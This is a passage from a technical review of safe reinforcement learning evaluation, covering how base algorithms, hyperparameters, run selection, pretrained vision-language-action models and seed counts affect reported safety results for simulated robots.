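| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest figure in every row, but the size of its advantage varied widely. On Racecar Goal, it improved on the plain update by 34 percentage points with PPO and by 3 with DDPG. A paper that tested only one of these methods would have reached a very different conclusion about ADRC's benefit on that task depending on which one it chose.

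The base algorithm mattered about as much as the controller. On Car Push, the violation rate fell by 26 points when PPO switched from the plain update to ADRC, and by the same amount when TRPO replaced TD3 with the plain update kept in place. On both tasks, TRPO with the plain update broke the limit less often than PPO with PID. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 25 points for PPO and TRPO on Racecar Goal, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

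In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO and SAC on four tasks at level 1, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier, giving every method 500 million steps of experience. SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all four tasks. On Height it earned a return of 4,988, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian earned more on Goal and on a speed-limit task with the Ant robot, where SAC-Lagrangian was overcautious, with costs of only 5.4 and 0.4. SAC took about three times as long to run, so a comparison with equal computing time could have turned out differently.

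Without a multiplier, SAC exceeded the limit on Height, while PPO stays within it. The earlier judgement that Height at level 1 is too forgiving to test constraint handling therefore applies to PPO but not to SAC.

The same method can learn the same task at different speeds in two pieces of software. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant speed-limit task in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds each. Both versions ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost around 25, but the CRAX version levelled off after about 1 million steps and the Safety-Gymnasium version after about 1.9 million. A comparison stopped at 1 million steps would have shown a large difference in return, even though the method was the same.

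### One setting that reverses a ranking

PPO's clip value, ε, sets how strongly it restrains each update. With ε = 0.3, raising an action's probability by more than 30% brings no extra gain, and with ε = 0.1 the threshold is 10%. The setting is unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 in CRAX's main experiments and also tried smaller values on three tasks at level 1, with three seeds and 300 million steps. FOCOPS has no clip value, so it has one return per task.

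| Method | Goal: ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.1 | Push: ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.1 | Reach: ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 37.2 | 25.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 | 37.3 | 31.4 | 81.4 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 82.1 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
| FOCOPS | 36.8 | 36.8 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 112.9 | 112.9 |

FOCOPS's ranking depends on ε. It leads on all three tasks with ε = 0.3, but with ε = 0.1 it comes last on Goal and Push and second on Reach. A reader who saw only the ε = 0.3 results would naturally credit its way of handling constraints. The best FOCOPS setting that Tomilin and colleagues found on Push reached 71.2, which is still behind, even though those runs lasted 500 million steps.

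The three PPO-based methods handle the limit in different ways, but with the smaller clip value their returns on Push are within 1 point of each other. On this task, the clip value matters far more than the choice among the three methods. Increasing the entropy coefficient, which rewards varied behaviour, had a similar effect, raising their returns to between 70 and 75. Changing the step size of PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier had less effect. Its return stayed between 24 and 39, and three seeds are too few to be sure that even this difference is real.

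The clip value also affected safety. On Reach, all three PPO-based methods exceeded the cost limit at ε = 0.3 (costs of 25.4 to 32.2) and met it at ε = 0.1. On Push, however, PPO-PID and P3O were slightly over the limit at ε = 0.1, with costs of 25.1 and 25.9. PPO-Lagrangian would therefore win there under a rule that disqualifies any method over the limit.

Constraint handling still matters. Ordinary PPO doesn't train agents to avoid hazards, whatever its general settings, and the results for Sauté show that an unsuitable safety setting can ruin an agent. But when two methods both meet the limit, a difference in their returns may have little to do with how they meet it.

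### Head starts

The starting point of training can also change a score. On the hardest level of four CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues compared direct training with two alternatives. In curriculum learning, the agent trained on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the steps on each. In transfer, ordinary PPO trained a policy on level 3 with no constraint for the first half of training, and a safe method continued training that policy for the second half.

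| Task | Curriculum | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reach | Helped every method except PPO-PID | Every method except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Pathway | Helped | Helped |
| Height | Helped | No improvement |

Of these four tasks, Pathway was also the one where PPO had come closest to staying within the limit on its own. Perhaps a competent but unsafe policy is a good starting point only when it needs a small correction. Four tasks are too few to establish that, and Reach shows that starting from such a policy can leave behavior that a safe method fails to undo.

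Transfer also makes harm harder to account for, because a cost rate that covers only the safe half of training leaves out the considerable harm caused in the unconstrained half. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot. A pretrained base model provides a much larger head start of the same kind.

### Choosing which runs to report

Researchers usually try many settings and report the best. The rule for choosing the best can flatter a method, particularly if it loosens the limit. Lu and colleagues provide an example in their work on the augmented Lagrangian. They tested two versions of it on three Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit tasks, one built on PPO and one on a newer base algorithm called SPMA. For each method, they selected the highest return among settings that satisfied

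**J_c ≤ d + ε,**

where ε is now an allowance above the limit of 25. They do not give its size for these tasks.

Suppose the allowance above the cost limit is 3, and one setting has a return of 3,000 and a cost of 24, while another has a return of 3,150 and a cost of 27. The strict rule selects the first, while the relaxed rule selects the second, whose cost exceeds the limit. Since higher costs often come with higher returns, the relaxed rule tends to favour settings that use up the allowance.

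Choosing the best of several settings also inflates a score through luck. If ten settings all have a true return of 3,000 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 100, the highest measurement will average about 3,150. A method with more settings to choose from has more chances of a lucky result. The table shows how many combinations Lu and colleagues list for each method, followed by its return and the distance of its average cost from the limit.

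| Method | Combinations | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian, SPMA | 504 | 3,202 (−2.7) | 2,933 (−0.7) | 1,687 (−6.1) |
| Augmented Lagrangian, PPO | 216 | 3,043 (+2.4) | 2,934 (−7.1) | 1,644 (−9.9) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 72 | 3,224 (−5.0) | 3,010 (−7.7) | 1,675 (−6.6) |
| CPO | 1 | 3,011 (−11.3) | 2,686 (+6.2) | 1,683 (+3.9) |

The search cannot have covered every combination, because about 800 hours of computing time allows only around 200 runs at 4 hours each. It was still unequal, since CPO had one fixed setting.

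Under the strict rule, the PPO version of the augmented Lagrangian fails on Ant, and CPO fails on HalfCheetah and Hopper. CPO's failures may reflect the lack of tuning. They can't result from selection, because there was nothing to select from. The relaxed rule did not produce a false winner here either. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return on two of the three tasks and stayed well within the limit on all of them, which fits the paper's claim that its method performs comparably to existing ones.

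Lu and colleagues also removed the division by 1 + λ from every baseline that used it, because it has no theoretical support and their own method does not need it. This compares the underlying formulas more cleanly but is a worse comparison of the methods as people use them, because a practitioner would keep the division if it helped.

Reporting the best of several settings can inflate a headline result even when the main comparison is sound. Zhang and colleagues state that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%. That figure matches a test in which they tried three values of one ADRC gain with PPO on Racecar Goal. The best value had a violation rate of 20%, against 79% for PID. In their main comparison on the same task, the rates were 47% for ADRC and 72% for PID, a reduction of 35%.

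### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Giving every method identical settings does not ensure a fair comparison. In the clip experiment, a value of 0.3 limited the performance of three methods but had no effect on FOCOPS, which doesn't use that setting. Researchers should instead give each method the same number of training runs for tuning and report which settings they tried.

To credit a difference to constraint handling, researchers also need to keep the base algorithm the same, along with details such as network size and the division by 1 + λ. Repeating the comparison on a second base algorithm, as in the ADRC experiments, shows whether the advantage holds there too. Every method should get the same amount of experience, including any spent on a curriculum or an unconstrained head start, and the cost rate should cover all of it. Equal experience is not enough if computing time matters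 to the user, as the slower SAC runs show.

The cost limit should be the same in training, selection and the final test. If researchers want to allow for noise, they can state the allowance in advance and apply it to every method. After choosing a setting, they should retrain with new seeds and report only the new runs, because the runs used to choose the setting probably scored a little better by chance.

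## What does a pretrained base model contribute?

A Safety Gym robot starts training by moving at random. A robot that follows written instructions usually starts instead from a vision-language-action model (VLA). This network has already learned to turn camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" into movements. Engineers can then train the model further to avoid harm. The finished robot's score reflects both the base model and the extra training, so the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

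Researchers can separate the effects of the base model from those of safety training by training one base model with and without a safety objective, or by applying the same safety training to several base models. Most of the published evidence comes from the first kind of experiment.

### Constrained training in simulated homes

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from SPOC, a VLA that learned by imitating millions of frames of expert behaviour in simulated houses. At each step, SPOC receives the instruction and images from two cameras on the robot, and can use information from the last 100 steps. To train and test it, the researchers built Safety-CHORES, a set of household tasks in 150,000 computer-generated homes. In Safety-ObjNav, the robot searches several rooms for a named object. In Safety-PickUp, it picks up an object in front of it. Safety-Fetch combines the two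 tasks.

Five kinds of behaviour produce a cost:

- **Corners:** getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** hitting something the robot saw earlier but cannot see now.
- **Fragile collections:** damaging or displacing fragile things while handling something else nearby.
- **Critical points:** tipping over something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
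- **Dangerous equipment:** touching things like a lit stove or exposed wiring.

Each violation adds a cost of 1. A blind-spot collision depends on what the robot saw in earlier steps, so its cost is assigned at the last step of that sequence.

Zhang and colleagues trained SPOC with PPO and a Lagrangian multiplier, for 15 million steps on each of the first two tasks and 25 million on Safety-Fetch. They set the cost limit at 20% of the cost SPOC reached when trained for task success alone. On Safety-ObjNav, the average cost fell below the limit within about 1 million steps. The table gives success rates and average costs per episode.

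| Training | ObjNav: success | Cost | PickUp: success | Cost | Fetch: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Task success only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty on cost | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The second row separates the effect of further training from that of the cost limit. Nearly all the gain in success came from training on the task. The cost limit added at most 4 points to success, but it removed most of the cost. On Safety-Fetch, training for success alone tripled the cost, perhaps because a robot that gets further into the task has more chances to hit things.

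Zhang and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 83.58% compared with task-only training. This figure matches the reduction in the sum of the three costs, so it depends mostly on Safety-Fetch. The average of the three separate reductions is 87%. The paper also gives two costs for the finished Safety-Fetch model, 8.08 in the main comparison and 8.98 in a later one. If the limit was 20% of 43.4, or about 8.7, the first cost is within it and the second is above it.

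The total cost also doesn't show which risks went down. Corners and blind spots accounted for 94% of the base model's cost. Compared with task-only training, training with a cost limit reduced four of the five types of cost but raised the cost from dangerous equipment from 0.020 to 0.065 per episode. Both numbers are small, and the increase may be due to chance. But a limit on total cost allows a robot to get worse at avoiding stoves if it bumps into fewer walls.

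### What the base model and the houses added

In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian kept only 24% of PPO's return. By contrast, the pretrained SPOC model found the object in 82.2% of Safety-ObjNav episodes even when Zhang and colleagues lowered the cost limit to 10% of the task-only cost, the same rate as with no limit.

One likely reason is that collisions interfere with household tasks. After task-only training, episodes with higher costs were more likely to fail (the correlation between cost and success was −0.39), so a robot loses little task performance by avoiding collisions. Another is that SPOC could already do part of the task, so early costs were less likely to prevent it from learning the rest. No experiment has separated these explanations.

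Pretraining may matter less to the final success rate than it seems, at least for navigation. Zhang and colleagues tested Poliformer, a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating demonstrations. It succeeded in 80.4% of Safety-ObjNav episodes with a cost of 9.2, close to SPOC's results after task-only training. Poliformer was not trained with a cost limit and cannot pick things up, so the comparison covers only navigation without a cost limit.

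Some of the improvement also came from the training environment. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method in one-room scenes without the special hazards, success on Safety-ObjNav fell to 64.5% and cost rose to 5.0, slightly worse than the fixed penalty achieved in the full houses. The type of Lagrangian update mattered less. Two alternatives gave costs of 1.6 and 3.3 on the same task, compared with 12.4 with no limit.

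### ShieldVLA: a penalty only near danger

A Lagrangian method penalises cost with the same weight everywhere, whether the robot is in an empty hallway or beside a shelf of glasses. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, apply safety training only where the robot is close to trouble. They train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the worst moment ahead if the robot takes a given action and then behaves as safely as it can. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state s and negative during a violation. The critic's value Q for taking action a in state s should satisfy

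**Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), E[max Q(s′, a′)]},**

where s′ is the next state, a′ the next action and γ the discount factor. An ordinary value function adds up future rewards, so many good steps can make up for a bad one. The minimum prevents this. If a robot is half a metre from a wall but moving too fast to stop, its margin is still positive while Q is already negative.

The policy learns only from the task reward when Q is comfortably above zero, and otherwise learns only to raise Q. The safety margin comes from a second pretrained model, which rates each camera image on such things as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. Tayal and Nambi calibrate these ratings against a record of which episodes contained anything unsafe.

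They compared their method with SafeVLA from the same starting checkpoint. Here success means completing the task with no violation at all.

| Method | Navigation: safe success | Cost | Fetch: safe success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 45% | 13.2 | 15% | 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.8 | 34% | 9.0 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.4 | 49% | 5.5 |

SafeVLA's navigation success rate is 59% here and 86.5% in its own paper, but its safety cost is almost the same in both. The stricter definition of success here probably explains most of the gap. If the two papers tested equivalent models, about a third of the navigation episodes that SafeVLA's own paper counts as successful included a violation, as did nearly half of the successful fetches.

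Tayal and Nambi describe the first row as a VLA fine-tuned without a safety mechanism, but its costs are close to those of the untrained SPOC (13.5 and 14.0) and far below the 43.4 that task-only training produced on Safety-Fetch. The gap between the first two rows may therefore include the benefit of reinforcement learning of any kind.

Tayal and Nambi tested five environments and report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, but the five reductions in their results average 47%. Their reported average gain of 13 points in safe success matches their results.

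In one of their tests, on a small wheeled robot, most of the reduction in cost came with the new critic and its image ratings, and the gain in safe success came from switching between reward and safety. SafeVLA had 34% safe success at a cost of 14.6. Using the critic as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty lowered cost to 7.8, with safe success almost unchanged at 33%. Switching then raised safe success to 54%, at a cost of 6.9.

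### SafeDojo: practising in predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm without physical contact. A video model predicts what the cameras would show after each set of actions, one network classifies the predicted attempt as a success or failure, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle. The policy learns from these predictions with a Lagrangian penalty.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks in which an obstacle stands near the target object (Level I) or on the path to the destination (Level II). Every method started from the same VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT already trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. The last column of the table shows safe successes as a share of all successes.

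| Method, Level I | Safety objective in further training | Task success | Safe success | Safe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No further training | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| PPO | No | 54.1% | 39.9% | 74% |
| SafeVLA | Yes | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| WMPO (also trains in predicted video) | No | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
| SafeDojo | Yes | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

SafeVLA and WMPO score equally well on safe success, but for different reasons. WMPO completed more tasks than the starting model without raising the share of successes that were free of collisions. SafeVLA raised that share but completed few extra tasks. SafeDojo's 8-point lead over SafeVLA comes entirely from completing more tasks, since the collision-free share is the same for both. On Level II, the two methods are nearly tied, with safe success of 49.6% and 49.5%.

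*VLSA* (2025) objects to this whole approach. It argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour still depends on a model's probabilistic outputs. Its alternative, AEGIS, leaves the VLA unchanged and corrects unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out. In *SafeDojo*'s Level I tests, AEGIS had the highest share of successes that were safe, 88%, but it reduced task success from 52.1% to 32.4%. Its safe success rate was therefore 28.5%, lower than the starting model's.

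### Successes that break a rule

All of these tests used tasks designed around hazards. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tested how safely VLAs perform the ordinary tasks developers already use to compare them. They recorded robots on two existing benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), without changing the tasks or the definition of success, then checked the recordings against eight families of constraints.

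| Constraint family | A violation occurs when |
|---|---|
| Arm–furniture contact | the arm or gripper presses on furniture with more than 200 N |
| Target–furniture contact | the held object presses on furniture with more than 200 N |
| Peak contact force | any monitored contact exceeds 200 N |
| Bystander displacement | an object unrelated to the task moves more than 5 mm |
| Transport tilt | the held object tilts more than 15° while the robot carries it |
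| Grasp slip | the held object slips down by 2 cm |
| Joint torque | the torque at a joint exceeds 87 N·m |
| Self-collision | the arm touches itself |

A force of 200 N is roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram object. Fan and colleagues took the figure from a safety standard for robots that work beside people. They based the other thresholds on hardware limits and practical references, not on how the tested policies behaved. They apply a constraint only where it makes sense. For example, the tilt rule does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because the robot has to tilt the bottle.

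An episode is safe if it breaks none of the applicable rules. Fan and colleagues report the share of safe episodes and the share that are successful but unsafe. Neither separates a push of 201 N from a blow of 500 N, so they add a severity index. For each violation, they calculate

**depth = min(1, (measured value − threshold) / (severe level − threshold)).**

For force, the threshold is 200 N and the severe level is 400 N. A push of 201 N has a depth of 0.005, a push of 300 N has a depth of 0.5, and any push of 400 N or more has a depth of 1. The severe levels for displacement, tilt and torque are also double their thresholds, and any self-collision counts as 1. Each episode's score is its deepest violation, or 0 if there is none, and the index is the average score over all episodes.

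If two policies each break only the force rule, in 20 of 100 episodes, both have a safety rate of 80%. But if one pushes with 201 N in those episodes and the other with 500 N, their severity scores are 0.001 and 0.20. The index still cannot distinguish 400 N from 4,000 N. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that a depth of 1 does not mean equal harm across rules. A cup that tilts by 30° and an arm that hits a cupboard with 400 N both score 1.

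A duration measure like EMCC, the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, would rank these events very differently, treating a displaced object as far worse than excessive force. In tabletop episodes with excessive force, the longest run typically lasted a single control step, while an object that the robot had pushed out of place typically stayed there for more than 40 steps.

### Near-perfect success, ordinary safety

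Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on the tabletop tasks, for 800 episodes each, and nine in the kitchens, for 900 episodes each. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, and each of those fifteen broke a rule in 18–28% of its episodes. In the kitchens, each policy broke a rule in 38–56% of its successful episodes. The table shows eight of the 27 results.

| Policy | Tasks | Success | Safe episodes | Successful but unsafe | Unsafe share of successes | Severity |
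|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 16% | 0.174 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 25% | 0.169 |
| VLA-Adapter | Tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 17% | 0.104 |
| MolmoAct2 | Tabletop | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.5% | 18% | 0.107 |
| π0 | Kitchen | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 38% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | Kitchen | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 47% | 0.195 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Kitchen | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 56% | 0.268 |
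| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 46% | 0.233 |

The share of episodes that are successful but unsafe can make a weak policy look safer than it is, because the measure excludes failed episodes, even unsafe ones. Of the nine policies, π0 has the lowest share in the kitchens, but also the fewest successes and the most severe violations.

Further training with reinforcement learning does not make a robot safer if the reward depends only on finishing the task. Two of the tabletop policies had been trained this way, and they were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of episodes. The 16 policies that had only imitated demonstrations averaged 78.2%.

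Some violations might persist even with a better base model. On 26 of 58 tasks, every policy that ever succeeded broke a rule in at least some of its successful episodes. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy included a violation. Perhaps that task cannot be done without contact that the rule forbids, or the rule is too strict for it.

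The choice of thresholds affects the scores more than the rankings. Fan and colleagues rescored the episodes with moderately looser and tighter thresholds, and the order of the policies mostly stayed the same. Halving the permitted force caused the biggest change. The simulated forces are approximate because the simulator smooths out very brief impacts.

### Learning from its own safe successes

Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels for training, which gives a clean comparison on a single base model. They ran 1,600 episodes with π0.5 on one group of tabletop tasks and selected 607 pairs. Both episodes in a pair began from the same situation and succeeded, but only one was safe. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models, to make the safe episode in each pair more likely and the unsafe one less likely. DPO needs no cost limit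 or multiplier.

| π0.5 on 200 test episodes | Success | Safe episodes | Successful but unsafe | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% | 0.107 |
| After DPO, average of three seeds | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% | 0.060 |
| After DPO, best seed | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.034 |

On average, DPO removed about 40% of the unsafe episodes and lowered success by less than one point. The average is a better guide than the best seed, which removed over 60%.

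Every preferred episode in the experiment came from π0.5 itself, so the method depends on a base model that sometimes completes the task safely without further training. No policy ever completed the drawer-to-counter task safely, so that task would have provided no pairs to learn from. SafeVLA's training doesn't have this restriction, because it can reward a robot for reducing a cost from 10 to 5 even if the robot has never reached 0.

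### Are more capable models safer?

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, conclude that they generally are. They built 66 tabletop scenarios with hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps, and sorted every episode into one of four outcomes.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
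| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

The policies rank in the same order on safety as on success rate. ACT, a weak policy, broke a safety rule in 54% of its failures, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-OFT. Lyu and colleagues infer that safety depends on the same perception and control skills as the task itself.

That may be right, but the comparison can't show that a better base model is the cause. OpenVLA-OFT builds on a pretrained vision-language model, while ACT learns its behaviour by copying demonstrations. The comparison covers only four policies, and they differ in design and training as well as in pretraining.

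Fan and colleagues studied many more policies and found a weaker relationship between success and safety. Of two policies tested on the same group of tasks, the one with more successes also has more safe episodes about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The link is stronger across different groups of tasks, but mostly because hard tasks reduce both successes and safe episodes.

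The two results are easier to reconcile when failed and successful episodes are counted separately. Across all of Fan and colleagues' episodes, 58% of failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of successes. If those rates held for every policy, raising success from 30% to 50% would reduce unsafe episodes from 47% to 40%, but raising it from 95% to 98% would reduce them only from 24% to 23%. Lyu and colleagues tested policies that succeeded in 32–48% of episodes, so there were many dangerous failures left to remove, while most of the tabletop policies in SafeVLA-Bench had hardly any.

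The kitchen results show that even this benefit isn't guaranteed. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of episodes and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 in only 43.1%, but they were about equally safe, at 50.1% and 52.0% of episodes. GigaWorld broke rules in 46% of its successful episodes and 49% of its failed ones, so turning those failures into similar successes would make it hardly any safer.

A comparison within SPOC comes closer to isolating capability. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the base model with and without the simulator's object detections. With the detections, the robot did not have to recognise its target by sight.

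| Version of SPOC | ObjNav: success | Cost | Fetch: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vision network | 58.4% | 14.6 | 14.0% | 32.4 |
| The same with true detections | 81.5% | 23.5 | 59.7% | 40.1 |
| Larger vision network | 38.0% | 17.6 | 13.5% | 41.4 |
| The same with true detections | 84.9% | 17.5 | 56.1% | 26.6 |

Success rose sharply in all four cases, but safety cost rose in two, fell in one and stayed level in one. Information about the target's location evidently doesn't teach a robot to avoid everything else. Models with the same success rate can also differ in safety cost. On Safety-Fetch, the SPOC version that became SafeVLA had the same 14% success as the smaller version here, but less than half the safety cost.

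### A very capable model with no robot training

In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case, a robot whose planner has had no robot-specific training. The planner is GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest general-purpose models. It controls the arm by writing a program that calls tools for seeing and moving, including a vision-language-action model (VLA) for the delicate parts of the task. It is instructed not to touch the obstacle.

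On the SafeLIBERO tasks, this agent completed 50.0% of episodes and avoided colliding with the obstacle in only 34.4%. Moving the obstacle by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. Astra had identified both the obstacle and the rule, and its written reasoning mentioned the obstacle, but the program still took the shortest route.

Xu and colleagues kept the model and changed the software around it. The agent must propose a route as a series of points, and a check outside the language model rejects any route that crosses the obstacle. A gripper can follow a clear route and still hit something as it comes down on the target, so a second rule covers the last few centimetres. If an obstacle is next to the target, the arm must approach from the opposite side. With both additions, task success rose to 81.2% and collision avoidance to 91.9%.

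The same model's behavior was either unsafe or fairly safe, depending on how the agent turned its plans into motion. Xu and colleagues also report that a stronger planner alone does not close the gap. For this kind of robot, a safety score for "GPT-6 Astra" means very little without a description of the surrounding software.

### One method on several base models

The table lists which of the two comparisons each study made. For SafeHarness, the software takes the place of safety training.

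| Study | One base model, with and without the safety method | One safety method, several base models |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | Yes, and with task-only training as well | Yes |
| ShieldVLA | Yes | Not on the same task |
| SafeDojo | Yes | No |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Yes, with DPO on π0.5 | No |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | No | No |
| SafeHarness | Yes | Yes, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

ShieldVLA's experiments covered several VLAs, but each used a different robot and task, so a difference between two VLAs' results could come from the model, the robot or the task. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, applied their training to several models besides SPOC, including EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook. Safety cost fell substantially and success held steady, which is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on anything specific to SPOC.

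To measure how much the base model contributes, researchers need each model's results before and after training. Suppose model A is unsafe in 40% of episodes before training and 10% after, while model B goes from 20% to 10%. The finished robots are equally safe, but training reduced the unsafe rate by 30 percentage points for A and 10 for B. Readers couldn't see that difference from the final results alone, and the base models' results alone would suggest to them that B was the better choice.

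Results with AEGIS, the filter that corrects actions at the last moment, suggest that the base model can matter a lot. AEGIS needs no training, so it can be added to any VLA. On SafeLIBERO with AEGIS, OpenVLA-OFT completed about 33% of tasks in *SafeDojo*'s tests, while π0.5 completed 67.5% in those of Xu and colleagues. The base model is the likely reason for a gap that large, but the two groups ran separate experiments and may have set up the filter differently. Confirming the cause would require one group to run both models with the same code.

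## How many runs and episodes does a safety claim need?

A safety score is an average over a limited number of training runs and test episodes, so it can look good by luck. Suppose one team trains a single driving policy and tests it in 10,000 episodes, and it crashes in 1% of them. The team knows this policy's crash rate quite precisely but knows very little about the training method, because another random seed might have produced a policy that crashes in 30% of episodes. A second team trains 20 policies and tests each in 10 episodes. It has a fair idea of how often the method's policies usually crash, but it can't estimate any one policy's crash rate precisely.

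It takes many episodes to support a claim that one policy drives a car safely, and many training runs if the claim is that a method produces safe driving policies.

### Why more episodes can't replace more runs

Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian ten times on MetaDrive Hard, changing only the seed. The average catastrophe rate (the share of episodes with a cost above 100) was 31.6%, but it ranged from 14% in the best run to 60% in the worst. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the uncertainty in such an average is roughly

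**standard error = √( σ_run² / n + σ_ep² / (n·m) ),**

where σ_run is the standard deviation between the policies' true rates and σ_ep is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. The published rates suggest that σ_run is about 11 percentage points and σ_ep about 45, which gives the following errors.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
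|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.4 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.6 points |

Spreading the original 500 episodes over 50 training runs helps a lot, whereas testing each of the ten policies a hundred times as much barely helps. But adding runs is slow, because each policy took nearly five hours to train.

Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give an error of 2.1 points, about half the real one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, likewise warns against treating 200 test questions as if they were 200 training seeds. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this mistake by basing their intervals for catastrophe rates on differences between whole runs.

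The choice of test scenarios adds further uncertainty. All ten policies drove in the same 50 scenarios, so if those happened to be easy, every policy would look safer than it is, and more runs would not reveal the problem. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which separates these sources of error in a grid-world task, concludes that claims about new maps need more test maps, not more seeds.

### How many runs are enough?

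Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on each of CRAX's eight level 1 tasks. They calculated how the 95% confidence interval around the average final score narrows as seeds are added. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction, averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost. This half-width fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then shrank only slowly with more seeds.

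A very small sample of runs gives uncertain estimates of both the mean and how much runs vary. To account for the uncertainty about variation, the standard 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean with two runs, 4.3 with three, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Goal and Circle but around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. Ten seeds are reasonable for detecting large differences, but some of CRAX's safety verdicts rest on average costs very close to the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with an average cost of 25.3. Even a half-width of 5% would put the true average anywhere from 24.0 to 26.6, so new seeds could easily turn that failure into a pass.

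Results from three seeds can also look more certain than results from 20. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds because the first three runs happened to score similarly and later ones did not. This can happen easily when a method occasionally fails to learn. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and their scores may be very similar. Ten runs will all succeed only 11% of the time.

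Even if every training run succeeds, the next one could fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that if all 50 training runs succeed, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run succeeds is 92.9% to 100%. By the same formula, when every run succeeds, the lower end is 84% for 20 runs, 72% for 10, and 44% for 3.

Comparing two methods takes more runs still. If runs of each method have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference between the methods is Δ, then a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with

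**n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 16 σ² / Δ²**

runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, applies this formula to runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The catastrophe rates on MetaDrive Hard vary more than that. Using the spread of each method's own runs, I get about 14 runs per method to detect a 12-point difference and about 80 to detect a 5-point one. Tetteh and Fleming had ten.

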